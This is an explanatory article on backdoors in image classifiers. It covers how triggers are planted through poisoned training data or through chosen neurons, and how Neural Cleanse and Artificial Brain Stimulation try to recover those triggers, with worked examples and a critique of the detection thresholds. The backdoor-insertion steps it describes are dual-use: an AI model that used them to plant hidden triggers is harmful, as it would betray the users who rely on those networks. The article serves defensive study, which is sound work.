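# Recovering backdoor triggers from image classifiers: Neural Cleanse, Artificial Brain Stimulation, and why their assumptions may fail for text

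## Backdoors, triggers and the task of recovering a trigger

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A face recognition network with a backdoor might name everyone correctly until a certain symbol appears next to a face, and then give one fixed person's name whoever is in the picture. Many authors call a backdoor a Trojan. Trigger inversion is the attempt to recover a working trigger from the finished network, using a few ordinary inputs and without having seen the attacker's trigger. Two methods from 2019 established this approach for image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the network output that label. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for Artificial Brain Stimulation,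 starts from single neurons.

### From pixels to label scores, and back

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a list of scores y, one for each label, which add up to one. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The digit recogniser used in the first experiments in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) takes 784 numbers (a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels) and returns ten scores.

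Between input and output lie layers of neurons. If aᵢ stands for the list of numbers that layer i produces, then

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), with a₀ = x.

Each entry of aᵢ is the activation of one neuron. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ, while the function φ is simple and fixed. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the scores favour the correct label and large when they do not. The training algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times across many labelled images.

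Trigger inversion uses the same calculus with the roles exchanged. The weights now stay fixed and the pixels become the unknowns. For some cost C, the gradient ∂C/∂x gives, pixel by pixel, the direction and steepness in which C would change. The search then repeats the step

x ← x − η · (M ∘ ∂C/∂x),

where η is the step size and M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to a chosen region (∘ multiplies entry by entry). What comes out depends on the cost. If C is the loss for the label "7", the result is an image that the network labels as a 7. If C is the squared distance between one neuron's activation and some high value, the result is an image that excites that neuron.

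*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which has the same lead author as *ABS*, generated an image for each person a face recognition network was trained to recognise. It started with an average of many faces and adjusted the pixels until the network's score for that person was close to one. Most of the resulting images looked nothing like the person, but they still served as training images in place of real photographs. The procedure optimises an input only to reduce a loss, so the input need not resemble anything in particular. Gradient descent also finds only a local minimum, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

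### What counts as a backdoor trigger

Gu and colleagues define a backdoored network by comparison with an honestly trained one. It must be accurate enough on clean inputs to pass the user's tests, but give a different label from the honest network's on inputs that carry the trigger. The wrong label may depend on the input. In one of their experiments, the trigger made the network label each digit i as i + 1. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the trigger sends inputs of any class to a single target label. This makes a search possible, because the defender can try each label in turn and look for what would make the network assign it to all other images. It also assumes that the trigger has only one target and works on every class.

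The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. The attacker also needs accuracy on clean inputs to stay close to that of a model without a backdoor, or the user will discard the model.

Networks that nobody has tampered with can also give wrong labels. An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration, often imperceptible, that an attacker has computed to make such a network misclassify it. Wang and colleagues distinguish these alterations from backdoor triggers on the grounds that a trigger works on arbitrary images, while an adversarial alteration has no effect on other images. This distinction does not hold for universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an untampered network misclassify many different images. They differ from triggers because nobody altered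 the network to respond to them. Gu and colleagues regard both kinds of adversarial input as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas someone inserts a backdoor deliberately.

A defender who has only the trained network cannot see how it was trained, so finding one pattern that fools it on many images does not prove that it has a backdoor. The defender needs further evidence, such as an unusually small patch or a neuron with unusual influence on one label, and the reliability of each inversion method depends on the kind of evidence it uses.

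### Planting a backdoor through the training data

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and then tests it on a private set of clean images. The dishonest trainer stamps the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gives the copies whatever label the attack requires and adds them to the training set. Ordinary training then teaches the network to respond to the trigger, since the trigger predicts the label very well.

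For handwritten digits, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The experimenters trained a network for each of the 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The networks missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped images, and their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network. All 90 would have passed the customer's check. For American street signs, the triggers included a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network labelled 90.3% of stamped stop signs as speed limit signs, and its average clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest network. The experimenters then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

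Their analysis of the street-sign networks matters more for defence. In a network trained to mislabel stamped signs at random, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer whose neurons each respond to only part of the image) that were active only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons carried the backdoor, they multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 and then retrained the network's final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The multiplication lowered accuracy on stamped Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but on clean ones only from 74.9% to 68.3%. So poisoned data can make particular neurons respond to the trigger even though the attacker never chose any. But here the neurons responded in groups, and a method that examines neurons one at a time relies on a single member of such a group being enough to reveal the backdoor.

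### Planting a backdoor through chosen neurons

The 2018 attack by Liu and colleagues starts from a network that someone else has trained and published. The attacker has the weights but none of the training data, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a shape and place for the trigger, for instance a square in a corner, and a layer somewhere in the middle of the network. In that layer they take the neuron with the largest total of absolute weights from the layer before, because weakly connected neurons barely respond to changes in the input.
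2. With the weights fixed, they optimise the pixels inside the chosen shape until the neuron's activation is as high as the search can make it. Those pixels are the trigger.
3. For every label they optimise a whole image, as with the faces described above, to replace the missing training data.
4. They retrain only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. Each substitute image appears once without the trigger, under its own label, and once with the trigger, under the target label.

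Retraining is therefore short, because the trigger already produces a strong signal at one neuron and the later layers only have to connect that signal to the target label. An arbitrary logo, by contrast, tends to have a small effect on many neurons, and the attackers found that they could not amplify this effect without disrupting the network's normal behaviour.

Their comparisons support this account. In a face recognition network, the optimised trigger raised the selected neuron, number 81 in its layer, from 0 to 107.06, while the same procedure left a randomly chosen neuron at 0. After retraining, the attack through neuron 81 succeeded on 91.6% of stamped images from the network's original dataset, compared with 47.4% for the attack through the random neuron. Both attacks worked almost every time on faces of people outside that dataset, so the choice of neuron seems to matter most when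 the trigger has to override a face that the network was trained to recognise. In a separate comparison, they optimised the trigger directly for the output score instead of for an inner neuron, and the success rate on the original images was 18.7%, compared with 100% for the version with an inner neuron.

Besides face recognition, Liu and colleagues applied the attack to networks for speech, age estimation, simulated driving and the sentiment of sentences. In the sentence network, the trigger was a sequence of five words in a 64-word input, and it succeeded on 90.8% of the original sentences.

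This attack matters for the defences because it ties the trigger to a neuron by construction, which suggests looking for backdoors among neurons as well as among pixels. It also supplied test cases, since Liu, Ma and colleagues published the altered networks and their triggers in an online repository. Wang and colleagues used two of the face recognition networks, which they call Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark after the shape of the trigger. Each trigger covers 7% of the image, and the success rates are 99.9% and 97.6% respectively. These networks should be easier for a neuron-based defence than for a patch-based one, because the attacker has routed the backdoor through a selected neuron.

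The literature cites both the attack and the neuron-based defence as "Liu et al.", which causes confusion. Yingqi Liu of Purdue University is the lead author of both, and five of the 2019 defence's six authors had also worked on the 2018 attack. His doctoral thesis, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, covers both. Citations of the attack dated 2017 probably refer to the technical report that first described it, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017). A third paper, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), comes from a different group, at the University of Maryland.

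### What the defender has, and wants to know

Organisations get trained networks from vendors and open repositories, and often cannot see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an American intelligence research programme on backdoors, gives this as the reason for concentrating on finished models. Repositories can also be poorly checked. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks, 22 of its entries listed no checksum for verifying the download. One popular model did not match its listed checksum, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

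The defender has the network's weights, and so can run it on any input, read every activation and compute gradients with respect to the pixels. The defender also has some clean, correctly labelled inputs, though how many varies. The 2019 defence by Liu and colleagues needs at least one per label. Wang and colleagues assume a set of labelled samples, which need not come from the training data. Their main experiments used the training images for the search, but they report that test images worked about as well.

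The defender lacks the training data, where stamped images with wrong labels might have stood out, and has never seen the trigger. Nor does the defender know whether there is one. Testing on clean images cannot settle the matter, since a competent attacker has made sure that the network passes. Guessing is no better, given that the trigger may have any shape, colour and position. This leaves three questions:

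- Is the model backdoored?
- If so, which label is the target?
- What is the trigger?

Wang and colleagues use "detection" for both deciding whether a model is backdoored and naming the target label, and "identification" for reconstructing the trigger. These three tasks are worth separating because a method can succeed at one and fail at another. It may correctly flag a backdoored network but name a label that the attacker never targeted. It may also find the right label and return a patch that produces that label every time but looks nothing like the attacker's trigger, much as the optimised faces worked without looking like anybody.

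How much such an error matters depends on what the defender plans to do next. A defender who can reject the network only needs to know whether it has a backdoor. But if they have to keep using it, perhaps because no other model exists for the task, they may want to block incoming images that carry the attacker's trigger. A substitute trigger helps with this only if it affects the network in much the same way as the original.

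## Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch that forces each label

Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse detects backdoors by finding the smallest patch it can that forces each label, then comparing the patches' sizes. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the method flags that label as the target of a backdoor.

### The argument from size

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving an image from the "stop" region to the "speed limit" region normally takes a large change, because the image has to lose the features of one sign and gain those of the other. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three labels, A, B and C, whose images lie along a line. In a clean model, an image of C has to move far along the line to reach A's region. A backdoor adds a second direction, which corresponds to the presence of the trigger, and a short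 step in that direction moves any image of B or C into A's region.

The argument runs as follows, with δ(i) standing for the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to label i, and |T| for the size of the trigger:

1. The trigger works on images of every class, so stamping it on any image produces the target label t.
2. The smallest change that has this effect cannot be larger than the trigger: δ(t) ≤ |T|.
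3. The attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice.
4. Clean labels have no such shortcut, so δ(i) is much larger than |T| for each of them.
5. Most labels are clean, and their values show what an ordinary δ looks like.
6. The target label therefore stands out by its unusually small δ.

The inequality δ(t) ≤ |T| holds almost by definition, since the smallest patch that works cannot be larger than any other patch that works. It could in principle fail because Wang and colleagues search for patches that succeed on more than 99% of images, while the triggers they planted in three of their own models succeeded on only about 97% of test images. A patch that meets the stricter standard might have to be a little larger than the trigger. In their experiments, however, every recovered patch was smaller than the planted one.

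The rest of the argument depends on facts about attackers and networks. An attacker can choose a large trigger, plant several, or make one that works only on certain classes. A clean network could also happen to have a small patch that forces some label. Wang and colleagues do not prove that clean labels need large patches, so the evidence must come from experiments.

### The mask and the pattern

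To find a patch by gradient descent, the defender needs a formula that turns a clean image x into a stamped image x′. Neural Cleanse uses

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Here Δ is the pattern, a full-sized image that holds the trigger's colours, and m is the mask, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel keeps its original colour where m is 0, takes the pattern's colour where m is 1, and blends the two for values in between. For example, a pixel of brightness 200, stamped with a pattern of brightness 0 at a mask value of 0.25, ends up with brightness 0.75 · 200 + 0.25 · 0 = 150. The same mask value applies to all of a pixel's colour channels, so for a 32 by 32 colour image the search has to find 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values. It uses the same values for every image, which makes the resulting patch universal.

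The attacks that Wang and colleagues considered used only masks of zeros and ones, in which a pixel either belongs to the trigger or does not. A direct search would have to choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of pixels, and it could not use gradients, because a jump from 0 to 1 has no slope. With a continuous mask, the gradient gives the effect of making the pattern slightly more or less opaque at each pixel, so the search can move in small steps. A continuous mask can still represent the planted patches, since 0 and 1 are allowed values, but it can also represent faint overlays that no attacker in these experiments had used.

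The mask values must also stay between 0 and 1 during the search. The published program for this part of the method, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), computes each value as m = ½ · (1 + tanh w). Since tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the optimiser can change w freely without producing an invalid mask. The program treats the colours the same way and scales them to the range 0 to 255.

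### What the search minimises

For a given label t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x.

The first term measures how far the network is from labelling the stamped image as t. The function f returns the network's scores for that image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the score for t. The loss is 0 if that score is 1, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Minimising this term alone would produce a patch that forces the label but could cover the whole image.

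The second term penalises large patches. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of pixels in the patch, so a solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. Counting pixels would again leave the search without a slope to follow, whereas the sum has the same slope for every pixel, however small its mask value. The mask values of pixels that contribute little to forcing the label therefore shrink towards zero. The weight λ sets the trade-off between a smaller mask and a lower classification loss.

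The L1 norm is only a rough measure of how conspicuous a patch is. A tint with a mask value of 0.02 across all 1,024 pixels looks nothing like the solid square, but its norm is about 20, close to the square's. Scattered pixels have the same norm as a compact block with the same number of pixels and the same mask values. The norm also does not depend on the patch's colours, so covering a white pixel with white adds as much as covering it with black.

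*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) drops the mask and minimises the changes to individual pixels directly. In the paper's experiments, this produced triggers that altered fewer pixels and succeeded more often than those of existing methods, and it took less computation. The patches found by a mask-based search are therefore not always the smallest available, so their sizes are better read as upper estimates of δ. This is harmless if the search overestimates the patch size for every label by a similar proportion. But if it overestimates the target label's patch by much more, that patch looks ordinary and the defender misses the backdoor.

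### Keeping the success rate fixed

No single value of λ suits every network and label. The patch stays needlessly large if λ is too small, and if λ is too large, the loss is lowest for an empty mask, which does not force the label. Patch sizes would also be hard to compare if one label's patch worked on 99% of images and another's on 60%. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the success rate above 99% and let λ vary. They report that detection does not depend much on the exact percentage.

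The program begins with λ at zero, so at first it looks for a patch that works, regardless of size. At each step of the search, it records the average success rate over several batches of images. After ten consecutive steps with at least 99% success, it gives λ a positive starting value. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 whenever the success rate stays at or above 99% for ten steps, and divides λ by about 1.84 whenever the rate stays below 99% for ten steps. In effect, the program shrinks the patch until it starts to fail, lowers λ until the patch works again, and then tries to shrink it further.

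The program saves the smallest mask that has reached 99% success and returns it when the search ends. The search ends once λ has moved in both directions and twenty steps in a row have each failed to shrink the best mask by more than 1%. If no mask reaches 99%, the program returns the last one it tried. Its size is not comparable with the sizes of masks that did reach 99%, so a careful user would check the success rates before comparing norms.

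Because the search pushes every label to the same success rate, the defender cannot use that rate to identify the backdoored label. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) shows this on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Across four kinds of backdoor attack, the triggers recovered for the attacked class succeeded on 99.3% to 99.5% of images, less than one percentage point from the rate for the other classes. The attacked class's mask was smaller by more than 13,000 units on average. But *CLIP-Inspector* also reports a gap of about 7,500 units for clean models, so a difference in size does not by itself prove there is a backdoor, and the defender needs to know how much mask sizes vary in clean models.

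### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every label, so it runs ten searches for a digit recogniser and 1,283 for a face recogniser that distinguishes 1,283 people. This gives one norm per label. It then tests whether the smallest norm is suspiciously small.

An obvious approach would be to count how many standard deviations each norm lies from the mean. The trouble is that an extreme value shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, which makes it look less extreme. Wang and colleagues use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead, because a few extreme values barely affect either. To obtain the MAD, one takes the distance of each norm from the median and then finds the median of those distances. The anomaly index of label i, whose norm is s(i), is

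|s(i) − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The factor 1.4826 comes from the normal distribution, in which half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median. The MAD is therefore 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1 / 0.6745 = 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. An index of 2 means the norm is two standard deviations from the median. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median. It ignores unusually large norms, since they only show that a label is hard to force.

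Suppose a network has ten labels with the norms 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5. The distances from it, sorted, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5 and 61.5, and their median is 7.5. The label with norm 12 has an index of 61.5 / (1.4826 · 7.5), or about 5.5, far above the threshold. By the ordinary calculation, it is only about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

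If the 12 were 55 and the other norms stayed the same, the median and the MAD would not change, but the index would fall to 18.5 / 11.1, or about 1.7. The method would not flag the label, even though its patch would still be the smallest of the ten. With these clean labels, the method flags the label only if the recovered patch has a norm below about 51.

The variation among clean labels matters as much as the size of the patch. If the other norms were scattered widely enough to give a MAD of 21 around the same median, even the label with norm 12 would score just under 2. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, the index cannot flag any small norm, because even an empty mask, whose norm of zero is the lowest possible, scores below 2.

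### The test on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves by poisoning the training data, as in the attack by Gu and colleagues. The target label was chosen at random, and the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the picture. Images stamped with the square made up 10% to 20% of the training inputs. The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the 2018 attack.

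| Model | Task | Labels | Image size in pixels | Planted trigger | Attack success rate | Clean labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 28 × 28 | 4 × 4 square | 99.90% | 0 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 square | 97.40% | 0 |
| YouTube Face | Faces | 1,283 | 55 × 47 | 5 × 5 square | 97.20% | 23 |
| PubFig | Faces | 65 | 224 × 224 | 24 × 24 square | 97.03% | 0 |
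| Trojan Square | Faces | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | Square, 7% of image | 99.9% | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | Faces | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | Text and symbol, 7% of image | 97.6% | 0 |

Neural Cleanse scored each model by the anomaly index of its smallest norm. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In every backdoored model, the target label was among those flagged. The backdoored models still scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2 when the search used half of the test images instead of the training images.

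The method was less exact about which labels had backdoors. It flagged 23 clean labels along with the target in the YouTube Face model, and one clean label in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues argue that this is not a serious problem, because the extra labels really are easier to force than the rest and repairing them along with the target does little harm. But a defender who wants to know which label the attacker intended would still have 24 candidates in the YouTube Face model. In this test the defender could choose the label with the smallest norm, which Wang and colleagues note was always the target. That rule would fail if the attacker had planted backdoors for several labels.

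The test supports the claim that clean labels need larger patches, at least for these networks and triggers of this kind. In every backdoored model, the norm for the target label was well below the smallest norm for any clean label. But the four networks that Wang and colleagues trained each had a small trigger that sent inputs from every class to a single target, as the argument requires.

The comparison also included only five different clean networks, because Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark come from the same original network. Five correct results out of five don't rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

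### Can the threshold be taken at face value?

The threshold of 2 is based on the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Wang and colleagues therefore give a label with an index above 2 a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. This reasoning assumes that the norms are normally distributed, which can be checked against their results.

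Neural Cleanse looks only at small norms, so only the lower tail of the bell curve matters. That tail contains about 2.3% of values, which would mean around 29 false flags among 1,283 labels. The backdoored YouTube Face model had 23, which seems to fit, but the clean model had none, despite having the same number of labels. Zero flags would be almost impossible if the norms were normally distributed and independent of one another.

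The other models also had fewer false flags than predicted. A clean network with 43 labels should have at least one about 63% of the time, yet none of the five clean networks had any. A network with 2,622 labels should have about 60, but Trojan Square had one and Trojan Watermark had none. The norms of clean labels seem to have a much thinner lower tail than the normal distribution used to justify the threshold.

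This leaves the 23 flags in the YouTube Face model unexplained. Training with stamped images may have made some other people's labels easier to force, which would fit the description of these labels as more vulnerable. It may also have brought most of the norms closer together, so that the same distance from the median produced a higher index. The published results do not settle the question, but they show that the number of flags can differ greatly between two networks trained for the same task. A defender who has only one of the two networks cannot make this comparison.

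Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the norms cannot be negative and that their distribution is asymmetric, but they note that later statistical work found the MAD suitable for asymmetric distributions too. This finding is a good reason to use the MAD as a measure of spread, but it does not justify the 95% figure for asymmetric distributions, because that figure depends on the bell curve.

Even if the norms were perfectly normally distributed, the figure would not be the probability that a model has a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) treats it as one, stating that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. Wang and colleagues similarly take an index above 3 to mean a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. The bell curve only describes how often a clean label would score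 that high, and the probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have one, and that a method catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the clean models. About 50 of the 60 or so models it flags are then clean.

The threshold of 2 is a convention. The neuroscience software library netneurotools identifies outliers with a score based on the same MAD, but its default threshold is 3.5, taken from a 1993 handbook by the statisticians Boris Iglewicz and David Hoaglin. Assuming a bell curve, a threshold of 3.5 would cut the expected number of false flags among 1,283 labels from 29 to less than one. The backdoored YouTube Face model, with an index of 3.9, would still exceed it. However, a stricter threshold misses backdoors whose patches are less exceptional.

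For some backdoors, no threshold on the anomaly index reliably separates backdoored networks from clean ones. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports the highest anomaly index of each network in a clean group and in a group with one type of backdoor. The two sets of values overlapped, and lowering the threshold to catch more of the backdoored networks would have flagged a considerable share of the clean ones. The paper proposes instead computing the probability that the most extreme value would lie so far out if every label were clean. This test accounts for the number of labels, so it is stricter for a network with 1,000 labels than for one with ten. On 25 clean networks, one version of the test gave an average probability of 0.59. A perfectly calibrated test would average 0.5, so the statistical model described these clean networks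 fairly accurately.

### The cost of searching every label

Each label needs its own search, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of labels. For the YouTube Face model, a search took 14.6 seconds on average on one Nvidia Titan X GPU, and all 1,283 searches took 5.2 hours. The Trojan models have about twice as many labels and a much larger network, and Wang and colleagues estimate that fully analyzing one can take up to 17 days.

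Neural Cleanse shortens the search by stopping early on labels that are unlikely to be the target. The search for each label finds an approximate patch within its first few iterations and spends most of the remaining time refining it, so a rough ranking of the labels is available long before the final sizes. After each iteration, Neural Cleanse ranks all labels by current patch size and compares the 100 smallest with the 100 smallest from the previous iteration. Once the two sets have shared more than 50 labels for ten iterations, it completes the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest patches and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the ordinary variation in size.

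For YouTube Face, the ranking stage took 35 minutes and the full searches another 44, for a total of about 1.3 hours, 75% less than the complete analysis. The anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the complete analysis, and the procedure again flagged the target label. It also flagged nine clean labels, down from 23. The results for the two Trojan models and their clean original also come from the shortened procedure.

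The saving depends on the target label being among the top-ranked labels early. In the YouTube Face model, its rank settled after about 12 iterations, close to when the ranking stage ended. If a target label's patch stayed large until the later refinement, the procedure could discard the label before the patch shrank.

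## Artificial Brain Stimulation: starting from single neurons

Neural Cleanse changes a network's input pixels and measures its label scores, while ABS starts with single neurons inside the network. It sets one neuron's activation to a series of values, holds the rest of that layer fixed, and records the score of every label. If some value makes the network give the same label for every available image, ABS marks the neuron as suspect and searches for a patch of pixels that drives it to that value. Liu and colleagues named the method after electrical brain stimulation, a 19th-century technique in which an experimenter applies a current to part of a brain and observes the response.

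### The two premises

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, which Wang and colleagues also make, is that the trigger works on almost any input, whatever its class. The second is that exciting a single inner neuron is enough to raise the target label's score, so the defender does not have to find a group of neurons that raise it only when excited together.

Liu and colleagues reason that training on poisoned data turns the trigger into a strong feature of the target label. Networks represent features through their inner neurons, so some of these neurons should respond to the trigger and push the network towards the target label. Liu and colleagues call these compromised neurons.

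This argument leads only to "one or a set of inner neurons", as they put it, and ABS may miss a backdoor that depends on a set because it excites one neuron at a time. Suppose five neurons respond to the trigger. If any one of them can activate the backdoor alone, exciting one exposes it, but if all five must be active together, exciting one changes nothing. The groups of neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their street-sign networks could have worked either way.

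### A ridge across the whole space

A label's score can be plotted as the height of a landscape whose horizontal axes are the activations of two neurons, α and β. In a clean network, inputs that receive the label tend to lie close together, so the landscape has a hill in one area. In a backdoored network, Liu and colleagues expect a sharp ridge across the whole landscape. In their illustration, it lies where α is about 70, for every value of β. The ridge has to cross the whole landscape because the trigger works on images from every part of it. It stays at one value of α because α alone can raise the score.

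A clean image is one point in this landscape, for example α = 20 and β = 0. Raising α with β fixed traces a straight line that must cross the ridge at α = 70. An image with β = 35 meets the ridge at the same α. A hill, however, may lie on the line from one starting point but not on the line from another. One clean image per label should therefore be enough, because any of the images can reveal the ridge and together they help rule out hills. Neural Cleanse needs more images because each one constrains its search. With only a few, it can find a small patch that happens to force all of them to a clean label.

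Liu and colleagues also tried ABS without any real images. They took 23 backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and generated one artificial image per label by optimising pixels, as in the 2018 attack. In 20 of the 23 networks, the trigger that ABS recovered from these images had a success rate of at least 80%. Liu and colleagues attribute the three weaker results to the artificial images giving their own labels much higher scores than photographs do. Stimulating the compromised neuron still raised the target label's score, but not always above the original label's, so the starting image matters more than the landscape picture suggests.

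### One neuron's effect, worked by hand

A neuron stimulation function maps one neuron's activation x to a label's score, with the other neurons in that layer held at their values for a particular image. Each combination of image, neuron and label has its own function.

In a very small network, neuron α might feed two neurons in the next layer, γ and θ, which in turn feed κ, the score of the target label. The other neurons in α's layer are fixed, so their contributions are constants and can be included in the biases. With suitable weights, the network computes

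γ = relu(x − 60), θ = relu(x − 70), κ = relu(γ − 2θ).

Written as one expression, the stimulation function is

κ = relu(relu(x − 60) − 2 · relu(x − 70)).

Up to x = 60, the inner neurons γ and θ are both zero, and so is κ. Between 60 and 70, only γ is active, so κ = x − 60, which rises to 10. Above 70, θ lowers κ twice as fast as γ raises it, so κ = (x − 60) − 2(x − 70) = 80 − x, which reaches zero at x = 80. Beyond 80, the expression is negative, and relu keeps κ at zero.

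| x | γ | θ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 76 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

If the correct label's score is 4 at every value of α's activation x, the classifier predicts the target label when x is between 64 and 76. A clean image with x at 20 does not reveal this, because the target's score is zero there and small changes to x do not affect it. A trigger that raises x to 70 makes the classifier predict the target label.

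### Why ABS samples the function

The function above consists of straight pieces that meet at turn points. The turn points at 60 and 70 come from the first layer after α, and the one at 80 comes from the next layer. An exact algorithm can compute all the turn points layer by layer, but their number may grow very quickly. If each layer has N neurons, the first can introduce about N turn points. The next can break each piece at about N more places, giving around N² pieces. After k layers, the worst case is of order Nᵏ. With 100 neurons per layer, three layers could produce a million pieces. The algorithm's worst-case running time is therefore exponential in the depth of the network.

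Real networks have far fewer turn points than this, but the exact algorithm still took Liu and colleagues hours on a complex network. ABS instead runs the layers after the neuron with a limited number of values of x and records the scores. The choice of values matters because samples can miss a peak. In the worked example, the scores at 20, 40, 60 and 80 are all zero because the whole peak lies between 60 and 80.

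ABS handles this partly by taking more samples between any three consecutive samples of a label's function that do not lie roughly on a straight line. That alone would not help here, since four zeros do lie on a straight line. ABS therefore also offsets the labels' sampling points from one another by a constant amount. This helps because labels share the inner neurons, so a turn point that affects one label often affects another.

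Suppose a third label has the score 3 − κ/5, which dips from 3 to 1 where the target's score peaks. If ABS samples this label's score at 30, 50, 70 and 90, it gets 3, 3, 1 and 3. Because of the bend, ABS takes extra samples between 50 and 90, which reveal the target's peak. Both sets of samples would miss a narrower peak that lies entirely between 61 and 69.

ABS also needs an upper stopping point, because relu activations have a minimum of zero but no maximum. Above the last turn point, every label's function is a straight line. ABS therefore starts from the activation that the image produces and increases it until every slope has stayed the same for several samples. It then takes larger steps to confirm this and stops. If ABS misses a peak, it can stop too early, because the flat run from 20 to 80 in the example looks just like the straight line above the last turn point.

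### Choosing which neurons to suspect

The sampled functions show how far each neuron can raise each label's score. For one image, a label's elevation is the peak of its function minus its score on the unaltered image. To get one number per neuron, ABS takes each label's smallest elevation across all images that do not belong to that label, then subtracts the second-highest of these values from the highest. The neurons with the largest differences become the candidates.

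Three invented neurons and three images illustrate the calculation, with A and B as the two labels that each neuron raises most:

| Neuron | Elevation of A | Smallest | Elevation of B | Smallest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 10, 11 | 10 | 9, 9, 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 7, 8, 7 | 7 | 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 15, 1, 14 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

ABS ranks neuron 2 first, although the other two reach higher peaks. Neuron 3 raises A strongly on two images but hardly at all on the third, whereas a compromised neuron should raise it on all three. Neuron 1 raises both labels, which suggests it represents something the two classes share. Liu and colleagues found such a neuron in a CIFAR-10 network, where it raised two labels by similar amounts.

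ABS can miss a backdoor even when its premise of a single compromised neuron holds, because its ranking of neurons is not always reliable. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe a backdoored network in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th and the top ten neurons did not lead to the real trigger.

### From a suspect neuron to a trigger

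A high peak shows only what would happen if the neuron reached a certain value. No image may be able to produce that value while the rest of the layer stays as it was. ABS tests this by searching for a mask and a pattern, which it applies with the same stamping formula as Neural Cleanse. For patches, the search minimises

w₁ · (change in the other neurons of the layer) − w₂ · (activation of the candidate) + w₃ · |m|,

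where |m| is again the L1 norm of the mask and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance. The minus sign makes the search raise the candidate's activation. The first term holds its neighbours still, as the stimulation function assumed, and the last keeps the patch small. A large penalty applies if the mask exceeds a set limit, which was 6% of the image in most of the tests. For photo filters, ABS replaces the patch with a transformation of the whole image and adds a term that rewards similarity to the original.

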